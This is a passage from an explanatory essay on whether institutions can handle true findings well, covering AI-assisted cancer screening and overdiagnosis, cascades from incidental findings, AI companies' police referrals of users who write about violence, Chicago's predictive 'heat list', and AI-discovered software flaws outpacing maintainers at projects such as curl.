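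Hernström and colleagues checked for this risk by looking at how abnormal the cells were. None of the additional in situ cancers of the main type, ductal, were low-grade. Twelve were high-grade, and so likely to become invasive, and nine were intermediate. The researchers concede that the intermediate ones could add to overdiagnosis. AI also helped radiologists find ten more triple-negative cancers, a dangerous invasive type, but 33 of the 53 additional invasive cancers were grade I, the least abnormal grade.

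An expert panel interpreted the same results more confidently. In *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, it says the additional cancers suggest real benefit "rather than overdiagnosis" because most were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. But a slow tumour that would never have bothered the patient can have the same features. They show that doctors found the cancers early or that the cancers were slow, and it is hard to tell which from a trial this short.

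The rise in sensitivity also does not show that finding more cancers made people healthier, because sensitivity counts every diagnosed cancer, including harmless ones. If all 76 additional cancers had been harmless and AI had not prevented any interval cancers, screening would still have caught 338 of 431 cancers, or 78.4%, compared with 73.8% in the control group. About two-thirds of the reported gain could therefore have appeared without benefiting anybody. The true share is probably much smaller, given the triple-negative cancers, but it cannot be calculated from sensitivity alone.

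Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that none of the three MASAI analyses included breast cancer deaths or overdiagnosis as an endpoint. The radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez, in comments for Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), praised the trial but noted that it had not evaluated long-term outcomes.

Longer follow-up may do little to establish whether AI prevents deaths. In their summary for patients, Welch and Black write that one woman in 1,000 avoids death from breast cancer by having ten yearly mammograms. At that rate, a single round might prevent about five deaths among 53,000 women. If AI increased the benefit in proportion to the 29% rise in detection, it would prevent one or two more. This estimate is rough, but a trial of MASAI's size could not distinguish so small an effect from chance.

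Follow-up could show whether the control group catches up in diagnoses, but only if later screening doesn't distort the comparison. If Sweden gives everyone AI-supported screening, radiologists will soon find the same faint tumours in the control group. The two groups' diagnosis totals would then converge even if all of those tumours were harmless.

### AI that finds polyps

Colonoscopy is the closest thing to a test case for AI and overdiagnosis, because researchers have run many randomised trials of AI-assisted colonoscopy and what doctors find leads directly to treatment. The software, called computer-aided detection, analyses the camera's video and highlights possible polyps, which are growths on the bowel lining. Polyps that can become cancer are called adenomas, though most adenomas never do. Doctors usually remove them, and a patient with enough of them has to come back sooner for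 another colonoscopy.

The trials mostly measure the adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Sánchez describes a trial by Repici and colleagues in which AI raised the rate from 40.4% to 54.8% among 685 patients. In another trial, with 1,058 patients, it rose from 20.3% to 29.1%. Most of the gain in the first trial came from adenomas less than a centimetre wide. Neither trial measured whether fewer patients got bowel cancer.

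Doctors who already find many adenomas may gain less from AI. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* (Hsu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 1,356 people at Taiwanese hospitals where detection rates were already high. AI significantly increased detection only among people with a positive stool test, an exploratory subgroup. Tiny adenomas accounted for the increase, and the patients' recommended check-ups became more frequent as a result.

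*The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Colorectal Cancer Screening* cites a pooled analysis of randomised trials in which using AI during colonoscopy raised the share of patients needing more intensive surveillance under American guidelines from 8.4% to 11.3%. For every 10,000 people who have a colonoscopy, 290 more must return early. Each return visit involves an unpleasant day of emptying the bowel, carries a small risk of bleeding or a tear, and takes an appointment that another patient could have used.

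The prevented cancers are much harder to count, so researchers estimate them with *microsimulation*. They simulate many imaginary patients, one year at a time. Each year, a patient may develop an adenoma, an existing adenoma may grow or turn cancerous, and the patient may die of cancer or something else. The researchers base the chance of each event on earlier studies. They run the simulation twice, once with a doctor's usual chance of finding an adenoma and once with the higher chance with AI assistance, then compare the number of cancers and deaths.

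One such model, by Areia and colleagues, estimated that using AI in American screening would prevent 7,194 cases of bowel cancer and 2,089 deaths a year and save 290 million dollars. These estimates are only as reliable as the model's assumption about how the newly found adenomas would have developed if doctors had missed them.

The number of cancers prevented depends heavily on how many people with the additional adenomas would otherwise have developed cancer. In the trial by Repici and colleagues, AI revealed an adenoma in another 14.4% of patients, or 1,440 in every 10,000. Finding these adenomas prevents 72 cancers if one in 20 of those people would otherwise have developed cancer, but only about three if the figure is one in 500. The same 290 additional people are under surveillance in either case. Most of the additional adenomas the software finds are tiny, and tiny adenomas are much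 less likely than large ones to become cancerous.

Medical bodies have reached different conclusions about this evidence. A guideline panel working with the medical journal *BMJ* advised against routine use of the software. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy gave a weak recommendation in favour, and the American Gastroenterological Association made no recommendation for or against it. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* attributes the lack of a firm recommendation to uncertainty about how much the software helps doctors find the more dangerous growths, whether it prevents deaths or the cancers that appear between colonoscopies, and whether it is worth the money.

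With evidence like this, the advice depends largely on how a panel weighs a likely burden against a possible benefit. The additional surveillance is close to certain and affects hundreds of people in every 10,000. The protection against cancer may be large, small or close to nothing, but it would matter a great deal to the few who received it. Two panels can read the trials correctly and still give different advice, because one wants proof of benefit before adding to patients' burdens and the other thinks most people would accept another colonoscopy for a small chance of avoiding cancer.

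Doctors may also come to depend on the software. Sánchez cites a study in which the share of patients found to have adenomas in examinations without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after doctors had started using AI routinely. Because the study compared two periods, some other change may explain the drop. But if AI use did cause it, a hospital that stopped using the software could find fewer adenomas than it did before adopting it.

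### AI that separates harmless polyps from dangerous ones

A doctor using detection software also finds more polyps that are not adenomas. Small ones in the lowest part of the bowel are almost always harmless, but doctors often remove them and send them to a laboratory because they cannot be sure of the type by eye. A second kind of software, computer-aided diagnosis, estimates a polyp's type during the examination. This is a real version of the "further test" in the earlier example of a growth with a 5% chance of being dangerous.

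*Beyond diagnostic accuracy* summarises a 2025 microsimulation by Bustamante-Balén and colleagues, who modelled 1,000 Spanish patients with an average age of 61 over the rest of their lives. In ordinary practice, doctors removed every polyp they found and sent it to the laboratory. With both kinds of software, they did not remove non-adenomas of up to 5 mm in the lowest part of the bowel, and they removed other polyps of that size without sending them to the laboratory.

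| Modelled effect of both kinds of software | Per 10,000 patients |
|---|---|
| Bowel cancers | 70 fewer |
| Polyp removals | 1,730 fewer |
| Laboratory examinations | 3,700 fewer |

Removals fell even though detection software alone should increase them. Patients also gained about two weeks of life on average, and the cost per patient fell from about €2,509 to €2,301. If these results hold up, changing the response to the AI's findings led to less treatment instead of more, without losing any true findings.

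The model compares using both kinds of software with using neither, so it doesn't show how much each contributes. Like the American estimate, the estimate of 70 fewer cancers depends on assumptions about missed adenomas. The savings also require doctors to leave a polyp in place when a computer classifies it as harmless. If doctors remove these polyps anyway "to be safe", the software increases the number of polyps found without reducing the number removed. Some classifications will also be wrong, and those patients will go home with an adenoma, though a very small one.

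### What would settle the question

Nobody has yet shown whether AI's additional findings reduce deaths from breast or bowel cancer. More studies of detection rates would not settle this, since few dispute that AI finds more. Researchers need to count deaths and advanced cancers in large populations over many years.

Suppose AI lowered the ten-year risk of bowel cancer from 80 in 10,000 to 70. A trial would need about 117,000 people in each group, followed for ten years, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. A trial measuring deaths would have to be larger still. Companies update their software far more often than once a decade, so the tested version would be out of date by the end of the trial.

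The studies in Quebec and Germany suggest a more practical way. Health services usually introduce new technology in one region before another. If they chose the order at random and had good cancer registries, they could compare regions with and without AI at little extra cost. They would have to start before every region had adopted the software. For neuroblastoma, some American doctors had called for widespread screening of newborns before anyone had tested whether it worked. Woods cites an estimate that by waiting for the Quebec results, the United States and Canada avoided unnecessary treatment for 9,200 children and saved $574 million.

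If a study clearly showed that AI detection did no good, people would still disagree about whether the problem was the findings or how doctors responded to them. Researchers could separate these explanations by varying both detection and treatment. In colonoscopy, they could assign some clinics to use detection software and others not to, then tell half the clinics in each group to remove every polyp and the other half to leave those that look harmless.

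If patients did better with AI detection under both rules, the case for finding more would be strong. If they did better only where doctors left harmless polyps alone, hospitals would need to adopt the software and the rule together. If AI detection did not help under either rule, as happened with urine tests for neuroblastoma, doctors would have good reason to stop looking for the smallest polyps. The researchers would also need to record how often doctors removed a polyp they should have left under the rule.

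## Whether institutions can leave a true finding alone

A rule to leave small polyps in place helps patients only if doctors follow it. People who want to fix the response to findings expect institutions to learn this restraint, but those who would rather not look for some findings doubt it, since doctors risk more blame for doing too little than for doing too much. Doctors did learn to hold back when they adopted active surveillance for prostate cancer, though it took them more than ten years. Restraint is harder with incidental findings, because nobody was looking for them and doctors often have no agreed plan for what to do next. AI companies face a similar difficulty when their systems flag something violent that a user has typed.

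### From a heart tracing to a catheter

Ganguli and colleagues mention one kind of fruitless cascade that begins with an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Suppose a 70-year-old woman has a routine ECG before eye surgery. She feels well and will never have heart trouble, but the ECG does show an unusual pattern.

The doctor who sees the warning could let the eye operation go ahead, but would have to answer for that decision if the patient then had a heart attack. A stress test, in which staff monitor her heart while she exercises, seems like an easy way to make sure, but its result is unclear. Sending her home now would mean ignoring two warnings instead of one, so a cardiologist threads a catheter into the arteries of her heart to look for a blockage and finds none. She has run a small risk of serious bleeding or a stroke, and her eye operation has been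 delayed.

Any of these doctors could have ended the cascade, but the abnormal ECG would stay in the patient's records, where another doctor might find it and start the cascade again. If five doctors read the records over the years, and each has an 80% chance of leaving the result alone, the chance that all five do so is about 33%.

### What American doctors reported

As far as Ganguli and colleagues knew, theirs was the first national survey of such cascades. In early 2019 they emailed it to 991 doctors on a panel run by the American College of Physicians. Of these, 443 completed it, a response rate of 44.7%, and 376 of those were eligible. The researchers weighted the answers by age and experience to match the college's membership.

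Almost all the doctors (99.4%) had seen an incidental finding set off a cascade. About 77% had seen one lead to an invasive test, and half had seen one put a patient in hospital. About 87% said that a cascade had harmed a patient of theirs. The most common harms were psychological harm (68%), the burden of treatment (65%) and the cost (58%), but 16% reported physical harm. In the past year, 69% of the doctors had themselves felt anxious or frustrated, or had wasted time and effort, because of a cascade.

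The researchers asked why the doctors had pursued the finding in their most recent cascade. They could give more than one reason.

| Reason for following up the finding | Share of doctors |
|---|---|
| It seemed clinically important | 59% |
| Practice or community norms | 44% |
| Concern about a lawsuit | 31% |
| The patient asked | 20% |
| Another doctor advised it | 20% |

Better information could weaken the first of these reasons. A doctor who learns that a certain kind of growth almost never matters may stop thinking it important. Knowing the odds helps less when a doctor is following local custom or worried about being sued.

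Far more doctors feared a lawsuit than had faced one. About a fifth had been through a malpractice suit, and 11% of those, or about 2% of all the doctors, had faced one over an incidental finding they failed to follow up. The fear may still be reasonable, because careful follow-up could be why so few patients sue.

After a cascade that uncovered something important, 34% of the doctors said they were more likely to order the same initial test in future, while 31% said they were less likely to after a fruitless one. Fruitless cascades are more frequent, so doctors might slowly learn to order fewer tests, but a third of these doctors said that even the first test in their latest cascade may not have been appropriate.

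Ganguli and colleagues define a cascade as the additional care that follows a finding. They conclude that a cascade may seem inevitable once a doctor has the finding, and that avoiding the initial test may be a key remedy. This supports people who would rather not look for such findings. Their survey shows that cascades are common, but it doesn't measure how often doctors let a finding go, because a doctor who noticed a harmless lump and did nothing had no cascade to describe.

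### Growths that nobody follows up

Hospitals also leave many findings alone by accident. *Neoplastic Incidentalomas in the Emergency Department* (Nasta, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) reports a search of a year of discharge summaries from one Italian emergency department. In 35,081 visits, the researchers found 53 patients with a newly discovered growth that looked like cancer. All 53 had come in with complaints that staff considered non-urgent. Staff sent 72% of them straight home, and most of the summaries contained no plan for follow-up.

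This is weak evidence about incidental findings in particular, because the researchers included tumours that may have caused the patient's symptoms, such as a bowel tumour in someone with abdominal pain. They also didn't trace the patients afterwards, so they could not say how many had follow-up. A doctor may have told a patient to see a specialist without writing it down.

A hospital that loses track of a growth gives the patient little of the benefit of active surveillance. It handles deadly and harmless growths the same way, and the patient may never learn that there was a choice.

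Fixing either forgetting or overreacting can worsen the other. Nasta and colleagues recommend automatic alerts to family doctors about growths that need watching. Alerts limited to those growths could save lives, but a cautious hospital that sends one for every growth will start cascades of follow-up care that it used to avoid by forgetting the findings.

### Whether size limits reduce the number of workups

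Doctors commonly try to solve both problems by using size limits to decide which growths to pursue and which to ignore. For lung nodules found on CT scans, many doctors use rules from the Fleischner Society, a group of chest specialists. The advice depends on the nodule's size and shape and the patient's age and smoking history. European guidance on adrenal growths depends on whether the growth is wider than 4 cm, how dense it looks on a scan and whether it produces hormones.

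Neither the American survey nor the Italian study shows that such limits reduce the number of workups. Ganguli and colleagues warn that guidelines may not reduce harm and could in some cases lead doctors to follow up findings more often or more intensively.

A new size limit for investigating growths can lead to more or fewer investigations, depending on what doctors did before. Suppose two clinics each find 100 small growths, 25 of them above the limit. Doctors at the first clinic would previously have investigated 70, and doctors at the second only 15. If everyone follows the limit exactly, investigations fall from 70 to 25 at the first clinic and rise from 15 to 25 at the second.

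Doctors may also be unaware of a limit on follow-up. In the American survey, 53% of the doctors knew of no guideline for the finding in their latest cascade, and another 8% said they had not followed the existing one. Two-thirds thought it would help to print evidence-based advice directly on scan and laboratory reports. Such advice could also protect doctors who do nothing, since they are harder to blame if they followed it. Some 42% of the doctors wanted malpractice reform, but only 16% thought that changing how insurers pay for care would help.

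### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

An AI company that finds a violent message has a harder decision, because people who have never used its product may die if it does nothing. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system detected a ChatGPT account that had broken the company's rules. OpenAI vice president O'Leary (2026) wrote in a letter to Canada's AI minister that staff then reviewed the account and banned it. They did not tell the police because they saw no "credible and imminent planning", the company's threshold for a referral.

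Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that in February 2026, according to Canadian police, the 18-year-old owner of the account killed eight people and injured about 25 in the town of Tumbler Ridge, then killed herself.

The flag in June correctly marked the account as breaking the rules. It did not establish whether the account's owner would attack anybody, and the reviewers did not think that her messages met OpenAI's test. Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, writes that the owner relied heavily on ChatGPT to plan the shooting. This does not necessarily contradict OpenAI's version of events, because she also had a second ChatGPT account, which the company discovered only after the police had released her name.

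OpenAI did act on the finding by banning the user. But a ban is in one way the opposite of active surveillance, because a company that closes an account stops seeing what its owner writes. The ban would have been safer if OpenAI had reliably detected her return, and O'Leary promised to improve the system for detecting banned users who return.

O'Leary also described a looser threshold for referrals. A user no longer has to discuss a target, a weapon and a time before OpenAI tells the police, and mental health and behavioural experts help to judge difficult cases. She wrote that OpenAI would have referred the account under these criteria. The company had begun to revise them some months before the letter, so the killings were not the only reason for the change, although Canadian ministers pressed for more afterwards. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman,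 who told the town he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement".

Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the attack. The police would have had about eight months to act. They might have found weapons and a plan, or they might have left after finding only a teenager who had written disturbing things but broken no law.

### More than 200 referrals

OpenAI now passes many more users' details to the police than it had previously disclosed. In a post of 30 October 2026, the company said it had made "over 200 law enforcement referrals" in the third quarter and that these were helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company did not give the countries involved, the number of arrests or charges, the figure for any earlier quarter, or how many conversations the referrals came from.

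OpenAI linked to news reports of two cases as evidence that referrals work. One case involved a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil. BBC News Mundo's *Peligrosa consulta hecha a Chatgpt provocó que la Policía lo detuviera* (2026) reports that he had exchanged messages with ChatGPT for almost two months about what the police describe as plans to kill his eight-year-old son, attack other people and then kill himself. OpenAI told the FBI, which told the Brazilian authorities. State police arrested him on 19 June, three days after they received the case. They say he meant to kill the boy by 20 June.

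The officer in charge said the police had corroborated everything OpenAI gave them. On the farm they found four bottles of unidentified substances and a rope tied in a knot. But they were still trying to find out whether the man had taken any real step towards a killing, such as contacting a hired killer, as he had apparently told ChatGPT. Under Brazilian law, planning a crime is not normally a crime in itself. He denies that he meant to harm his son, and his lawyer says he was talking nonsense to a chatbot. A court released him after 54 days because the investigation was slow. In September he still faced no charges, but he had to wear an electronic tag and stay away from the boy.

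The referral may have saved a child's life if the man was serious, but if he wasn't, it took nearly two months of freedom from an innocent man. According to Rijo, the lawyer also complains that OpenAI handed over only the man's questions, without ChatGPT's replies. Even if the record is accurate, a reader may need those replies to judge it.

The other report was about a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida. It appears to be the one described in Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested*, in which a 25-year-old former financial analyst told ChatGPT in March that he would kill his ex-girlfriend by the end of the month. He received eight years of probation and two years of electronic monitoring. This case is better evidence for referrals than the Brazilian one because a real woman was in possible danger and the man was sentenced, although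 a sentence for threatening someone does not prove that he would have killed her.

The Brazilian arrest came before the third quarter began, and the Florida messages date from March. If OpenAI's Florida example is that same case, neither of its examples comes from the 200 referrals it was announcing. OpenAI has promised a public safety report every six months. The first, due in early 2027, will cover the second half of 2026. Rijo notes that the company has not committed to giving even the number of referrals in each country, so the first report may not show what came of the referrals.

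*ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) describes some milder responses. ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation in which someone seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may temporarily suspend an account if this happens several times. Since July, parents with linked accounts have received an alert if OpenAI closes a teenager's account over violence. A parent knows the child and may be better able than a reviewer or a police officer to tell a bad joke from a plan. But a parent could also overreact, or be the person the child is angry with.

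### An arrest over a diary

Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, also reports some users. TechSpot's *Florida woman used Claude as a diary* (2026) summarises an arrest report stating that on 26 September 2026 a woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, wrote that she would attack the local sheriff's office. According to Wilkins, Anthropic's software flagged the conversation, an employee read it and judged the threat credible, and the company told the police. They arrested her for making a written threat of violence. The sheriff said she had admitted to using Claude like a diary.

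Slashdot's *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (2026) adds that she later mentioned acquiring a new gun, which makes the decision to report her easier to understand. It also cites a count by Tom's Hardware, a technology site, that puts this as at least the third such conversation to reach the police since August. The maximum sentence is 15 years, according to IBTimes UK's *Florida Woman Faces Up to 15 Years* (2026). Most of the public information comes from the arrest report, and Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026) noted in early October that Anthropic had not confirmed the case.

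If she did think of Claude as a diary, she was not trying to frighten anyone, and the sheriff's office learned of her words only because Anthropic passed them on. But someone who really plans a shooting might also write about it in a diary, so the words Anthropic could see were consistent with her planning one or not.

| Flagged user | What the flag got right | What it could not show | What happened next |
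|---|---|---|---|
| Tumbler Ridge, June 2025 | She had broken OpenAI's rules | Whether she would attack anyone | OpenAI banned her without a referral, and she killed eight people |
| Brazil, 2026 | He had written about killing his son | Whether he had begun to carry out a plan | 54 days in custody, and no charges by September |
| Florida, ChatGPT | He had written that he would kill his ex-girlfriend | Whether he would have done it | Eight years of probation |
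| Florida, Claude | She had written that she would attack a sheriff's office | Whether she meant it | Arrest on a felony charge |

These four cases are a poor guide to what usually follows a referral, because journalists hear about a flagged user only after an attack or an arrest. If the police visited most of the 200 people, talked briefly and left, few of those visits would make the news. Most visits that needlessly led to someone losing a job or frightened a family would also go unreported.

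### What a lower threshold costs

Both silence and reporting can do serious harm. Eight people died in Tumbler Ridge after a company saw a warning sign and did not report it. Referring many more users to the police will prevent some attacks, but it will also send officers to many people who would never have hurt anyone. Some of those people may have been using a chatbot to work through violent thoughts, and others may stop doing so if they expect a police visit. Whether stopping is good or bad depends on whether the chatbot was calming them down or encouraging them.

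An invented example shows how the balance shifts as the threshold for referral falls. In one year, a company correctly flags 1,000 users who have written that they will attack somebody. Unless stopped, two of them will do so, and each will kill eight people, as many as died in Tumbler Ridge. Under a strict rule, the company refers to the police only the 50 users who have named a target, a weapon and a time, including one of the two attackers. Under a loose rule, it refers all 1,000. The police stop half of the attackers they hear about.

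| Rule | People referred | Of these, would never have attacked | Expected deaths from attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refer nobody | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Strict | 50 | 49 | 12 |
| Loose | 1,000 | 998 | 8 |

The strict rule saves four lives with 50 referrals. The loose rule saves four more but needs another 950 referrals, or about 240 for each additional life. If more than one in 240 of those extra referrals led to a death, such as a police shooting during a raid or a suicide after an arrest, they would cause more deaths than they prevented. If such deaths were much rarer, the loose rule would save more lives than the strict one, but those lives would have to be weighed against the frightening visits and needless arrests.

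The right threshold for referring users to the police depends heavily on what the police do. A quiet visit from an officer and a counsellor might do so little harm that OpenAI should refer almost everyone. If the police arrest each person and hold them for weeks, the company should refer far fewer. OpenAI sets one threshold for users in many countries, but the response depends on the local police and courts. The company can at least ask them what they did with earlier referrals before it sends more.

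The largest uncertainty is the number of real attackers. If 20 of the 1,000 were real attackers instead of two, and the additional 950 referrals caught ten of them, the loose rule would save one life for every 24 additional referrals. Nobody has published a good estimate of how many people who describe an attack to a chatbot go on to commit one. It is hard to make one from referrals, because when the police intervene and nothing happens, they cannot tell whether they prevented an attack. Doctors likewise cannot tell whether a patient who does well after surgery for a small tumour needed the operation.

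### Chicago's list of people at risk

In 2013, Chicago's police began a pilot of the Strategic Subjects List, widely known as the "heat list". The list contained 426 people whom a statistical model rated as most at risk of gun violence, whether as victims or as shooters. The department passed their names to local commanders so that officers could intervene early.

In *Predictions put into practice* (2016), an evaluation of the pilot by the research organisation RAND, Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood compared people on the list with people who had similar records but were not on it. Those on the list were no more or less likely to be victims of a shooting or homicide, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The list had no detectable effect on the number of homicides in the city. Commanders had received little guidance on what to do with the names, and the researchers suggested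 that some officers may have used the list to find suspects after shootings.

The study was not a randomised trial, so the two groups may have differed in ways the researchers could not measure. It also does not show that the additional arrests were wrong. If the list led detectives to people who had shot someone, it may have helped to solve crimes, though the police had promised a different benefit. The police replied that the study covered an early version of the list that they had since improved.

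The best known person on the list is Robert McDaniel, who told his story to Matt Stroud for *Heat Listed* (2021), an article in The Verge. In 2013 police officers came to his home with a social worker and told him that an algorithm had predicted he would be involved in a shooting, but not whether he would be the shooter or the victim. He had a record of minor offences, but not of violence. He says neighbours noticed the attention from the police and began to suspect that he was an informer. He was later shot on two occasions, and he believes this suspicion was the reason.

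It is well established that McDaniel was on the list, that officers visited him and that he was later shot. The link between the visit and the shootings rests on his own account. He lived in a neighbourhood with a lot of gun violence, and the model had rated him as in danger before the visit, so someone might have shot him anyway. But if he is right, the police helped cause the shootings they were trying to prevent, and a check of the model's accuracy would have counted his case as a correct prediction.

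At best, the list accurately identified people at raised risk of being involved in a shooting. It did not distinguish future victims, who needed protection, from future shooters, whom officers might need to watch. The Chicago police eventually scored nearly 400,000 people. They stopped using the list in late 2019, more than three years after the RAND study, which shows that an institution can give up a source of findings but may take years to do so.

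### What would settle the question

Researchers could test whether doctors will leave a harmless growth alone when clearly told that they may. They could randomly assign some hospitals to print on each scan report the chance that a growth of that size is dangerous, along with advice to do nothing if the chance is low enough. Other hospitals would keep their usual reports. Over several years, the researchers would count the workups and the missed dangerous growths in both groups. They would need to include workups that a different doctor started later, since an old finding can set off a new cascade of follow-up.

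If workups fell sharply and few patients came to harm, better responses to findings would look like a realistic remedy. If doctors kept investigating growths despite instructions in the report to ignore them, the case for not detecting those growths would be much stronger.

Referrals to the police are harder to test because attacks are so rare. OpenAI's figure was 200 in a quarter, or around 800 a year if that rate holds. If one in 500 of those people would have attacked somebody, there would be fewer than two attacks a year to prevent, and showing that referrals had prevented any would take a very long time. Independent researchers could measure the harms much sooner, by finding out within a year how many of the 800 had been arrested, charged, injured or sent to hospital, and how many had lost a job or contact with their children.

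To roughly estimate the benefit, the researchers could record how often the police found a weapon, an identified target or practical preparations. They could also compare people whose messages fell just above OpenAI's threshold with people whose messages fell just below it. The two groups would be similar, except that the police would know about only the first. If the people just below the threshold rarely went on to hurt anyone, lowering it further would be hard to justify. Researchers could make this comparison only if the company kept records of the cases it decided not to refer, and let them match those cases to court and hospital records without exposing the users.

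When people show no sign of immediate danger, health services could also compare responses directly by randomly offering some a visit from a mental health team and others a call from a counsellor. If a gentler response led to fewer arrests without increasing violence, companies could reasonably act on weaker warnings than they can when the police are the only people to tell.

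## What happens when software flaws are found faster than they can be fixed

An institution may know how to respond to a true finding but lack the staff to do it. Those who want to improve the response would hire more people, while those who would rather not look for some findings would slow the search. Software security is a good test of this disagreement because in 2026 AI systems began finding real flaws in widely used programs much faster than programmers could repair them.

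### From discovery to repair

A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that an attacker could exploit, for instance to steal data. Many important programs are open source, which means that anyone can read and reuse the code. The people who look after such a program, its *maintainers*, are often unpaid volunteers. A flaw usually goes through five steps:

1. Somebody finds the flaw and reports it privately to the maintainers.
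2. The maintainers check whether it is real and how serious it is.
3. They write and test a *patch*, a change to the code that removes the flaw.
4. They release a new version of the program and publish a notice, usually with an entry in the international catalogue of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE).
5. Users install the new version.

Users are exposed to a flaw until they install the update that fixes it. Before the flaw is publicly disclosed, an attacker has to find it independently or get hold of the private report. Afterwards, any attacker can read about it and look for people who haven't updated. By convention, finders keep a flaw secret for 90 days, or until about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner, as Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains. This gives users time to update if the maintainers can write the patch in time.

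Even a finished patch may not reach users. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) discusses fixes that exist in a project's main code but not in a released version. Daniel Stenberg leads development of curl, a data transfer program with perhaps 30 billion installations. In *There's a libcurl.dll in my system32*, Stenberg (2026) recalls that a large American power company found an outdated copy of curl's code on a Windows computer and asked the curl team to update it. The team couldn't, because another application had installed the copy and only that application's developers could safely replace it.

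### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 partner organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased model that was very good at finding software flaws. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Outside security firms checked some of the findings before Anthropic reported them.

*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded the number of flaws that Anthropic had reported and the number that maintainers had patched by 22 May. The later figures come from the 2 November update of the same dashboard (Anthropic, 2026), which covers findings from several Claude models.

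| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Found by AI | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Checked | 1,752 (only those the model rated high or critical) | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 (of those 1,752) | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

Many of the reports did not go through the check, partly because some maintainers had asked for everything at once. There were 1,129 unchecked reports in May and 3,225 in November, and some may be false.

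In the 23 weeks between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 149 findings a week, and maintainers patched about 23. The number of reports without a known patch rose from 1,499 to 4,458. In May, Anthropic could partly explain the small number of patches by the fact that the 90 days had not yet passed. By November, that period had passed for everything reported in May. Even if all 629 patches had been for those reports, 967 of the reports would still have had no known patch.

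Some of the 967 will be false alarms, duplicates or flaws that maintainers decided not to fix, and some will already have been fixed, because Anthropic misses some patches that maintainers release without a notice. But these cases probably don't explain the whole gap, since Anthropic itself describes the small number of patches as partly a real problem.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the researcher Patrick Garrity, counts only 217 fixed flaws in Anthropic's public ledger of findings, and 15 new ones since September. The dashboard shows patches rising from 421 to 629 over the same period. Anthropic had not answered questions about Garrity's criticism when Poireault (2026) reported it in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. By either count, most of the reported findings have no known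 patch.

Checking possible flaws also takes too long. According to Poireault, Anthropic said in October that it had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws and was "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". It then launched OSS Scanner, a service that lets maintainers request a scan and check the results themselves. Maintainers get findings sooner this way but have more work to do.

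Anthropic reported in May that some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design patches, and that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard*, the company now considers how serious a flaw is and how many reports the maintainers already have before it contacts them. Slower reporting gives maintainers some relief, but it leaves flaws in place because the people who could fix them don't yet know about them. In May, another 827 confirmed flaws that Anthropic rated high or critical were waiting to be reported.

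### Why accurate reports were harder on curl than false ones

In 2025 and early 2026, people sent the curl project many AI-written reports of flaws that did not exist. On 1 February 2026, the maintainers stopped paying rewards for real flaws, hoping to discourage the false reports. Within a few months the false reports had almost disappeared, but accurate ones were arriving faster than ever. Stenberg, in *ignore the slop*, calls this new problem "much harder".

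By May, curl was receiving more than one report a day, twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024. In April, about 15% or 16% of reports described a real vulnerability, at least as high a share as before AI-written reports became common. For much of the year, about another 43% described bugs that did not affect security, so more than half of the reports were about real problems.

When a report of a flaw is accurate, maintainers have to write a patch, work out which versions are affected, and prepare a public notice, whereas they can close a false report once they recognize that it is false. As the reports became more accurate, each one took more work on average, and maintainers also received more of them.

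Stenberg describes a security team of seven experienced maintainers. By May he was spending almost all his working time on reports, and his wife had told him for the first time that she was worried about his hours. He was also concerned about his colleagues. The team fixed a record 18 vulnerabilities in its June release, but Stenberg says this left time for fewer new features than they had wanted.

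The maintainers then refused all vulnerability reports throughout July, except from customers with paid support contracts. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *curl summer of bliss* that if there was an emergency, they would read about it in August. No emergency came. In *What the bliss taught us*, Stenberg (2026) says they rested, caught up on neglected work and felt relieved within days. They had expected many saved-up reports when they reopened, but only seven arrived in the first week, one of them a confirmed flaw of low severity, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] August 8, 2026*.

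The pause shows that an institution can ignore true findings for a month without obvious disaster, but not that doing so is safe. Stenberg said he would be surprised if attackers had gained an advantage, but that nobody knew yet. In September the team received a report of one of curl's worst flaws in years and confirmed it within hours. If the same report had come on 1 July, nobody on the team would have read it for about a month.

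Stenberg does not think the team could ignore reports permanently, and he argues that leaving a real flaw in place because an AI found it would betray curl's users. The team has discussed dismissing all low-severity flaws, but Stenberg explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that a finder can appeal, and another body can then give the flaw a CVE entry. The team therefore cannot simply discard a signal, as the free-information theorem assumes a decision maker can.

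### Firefox fixed 271 flaws

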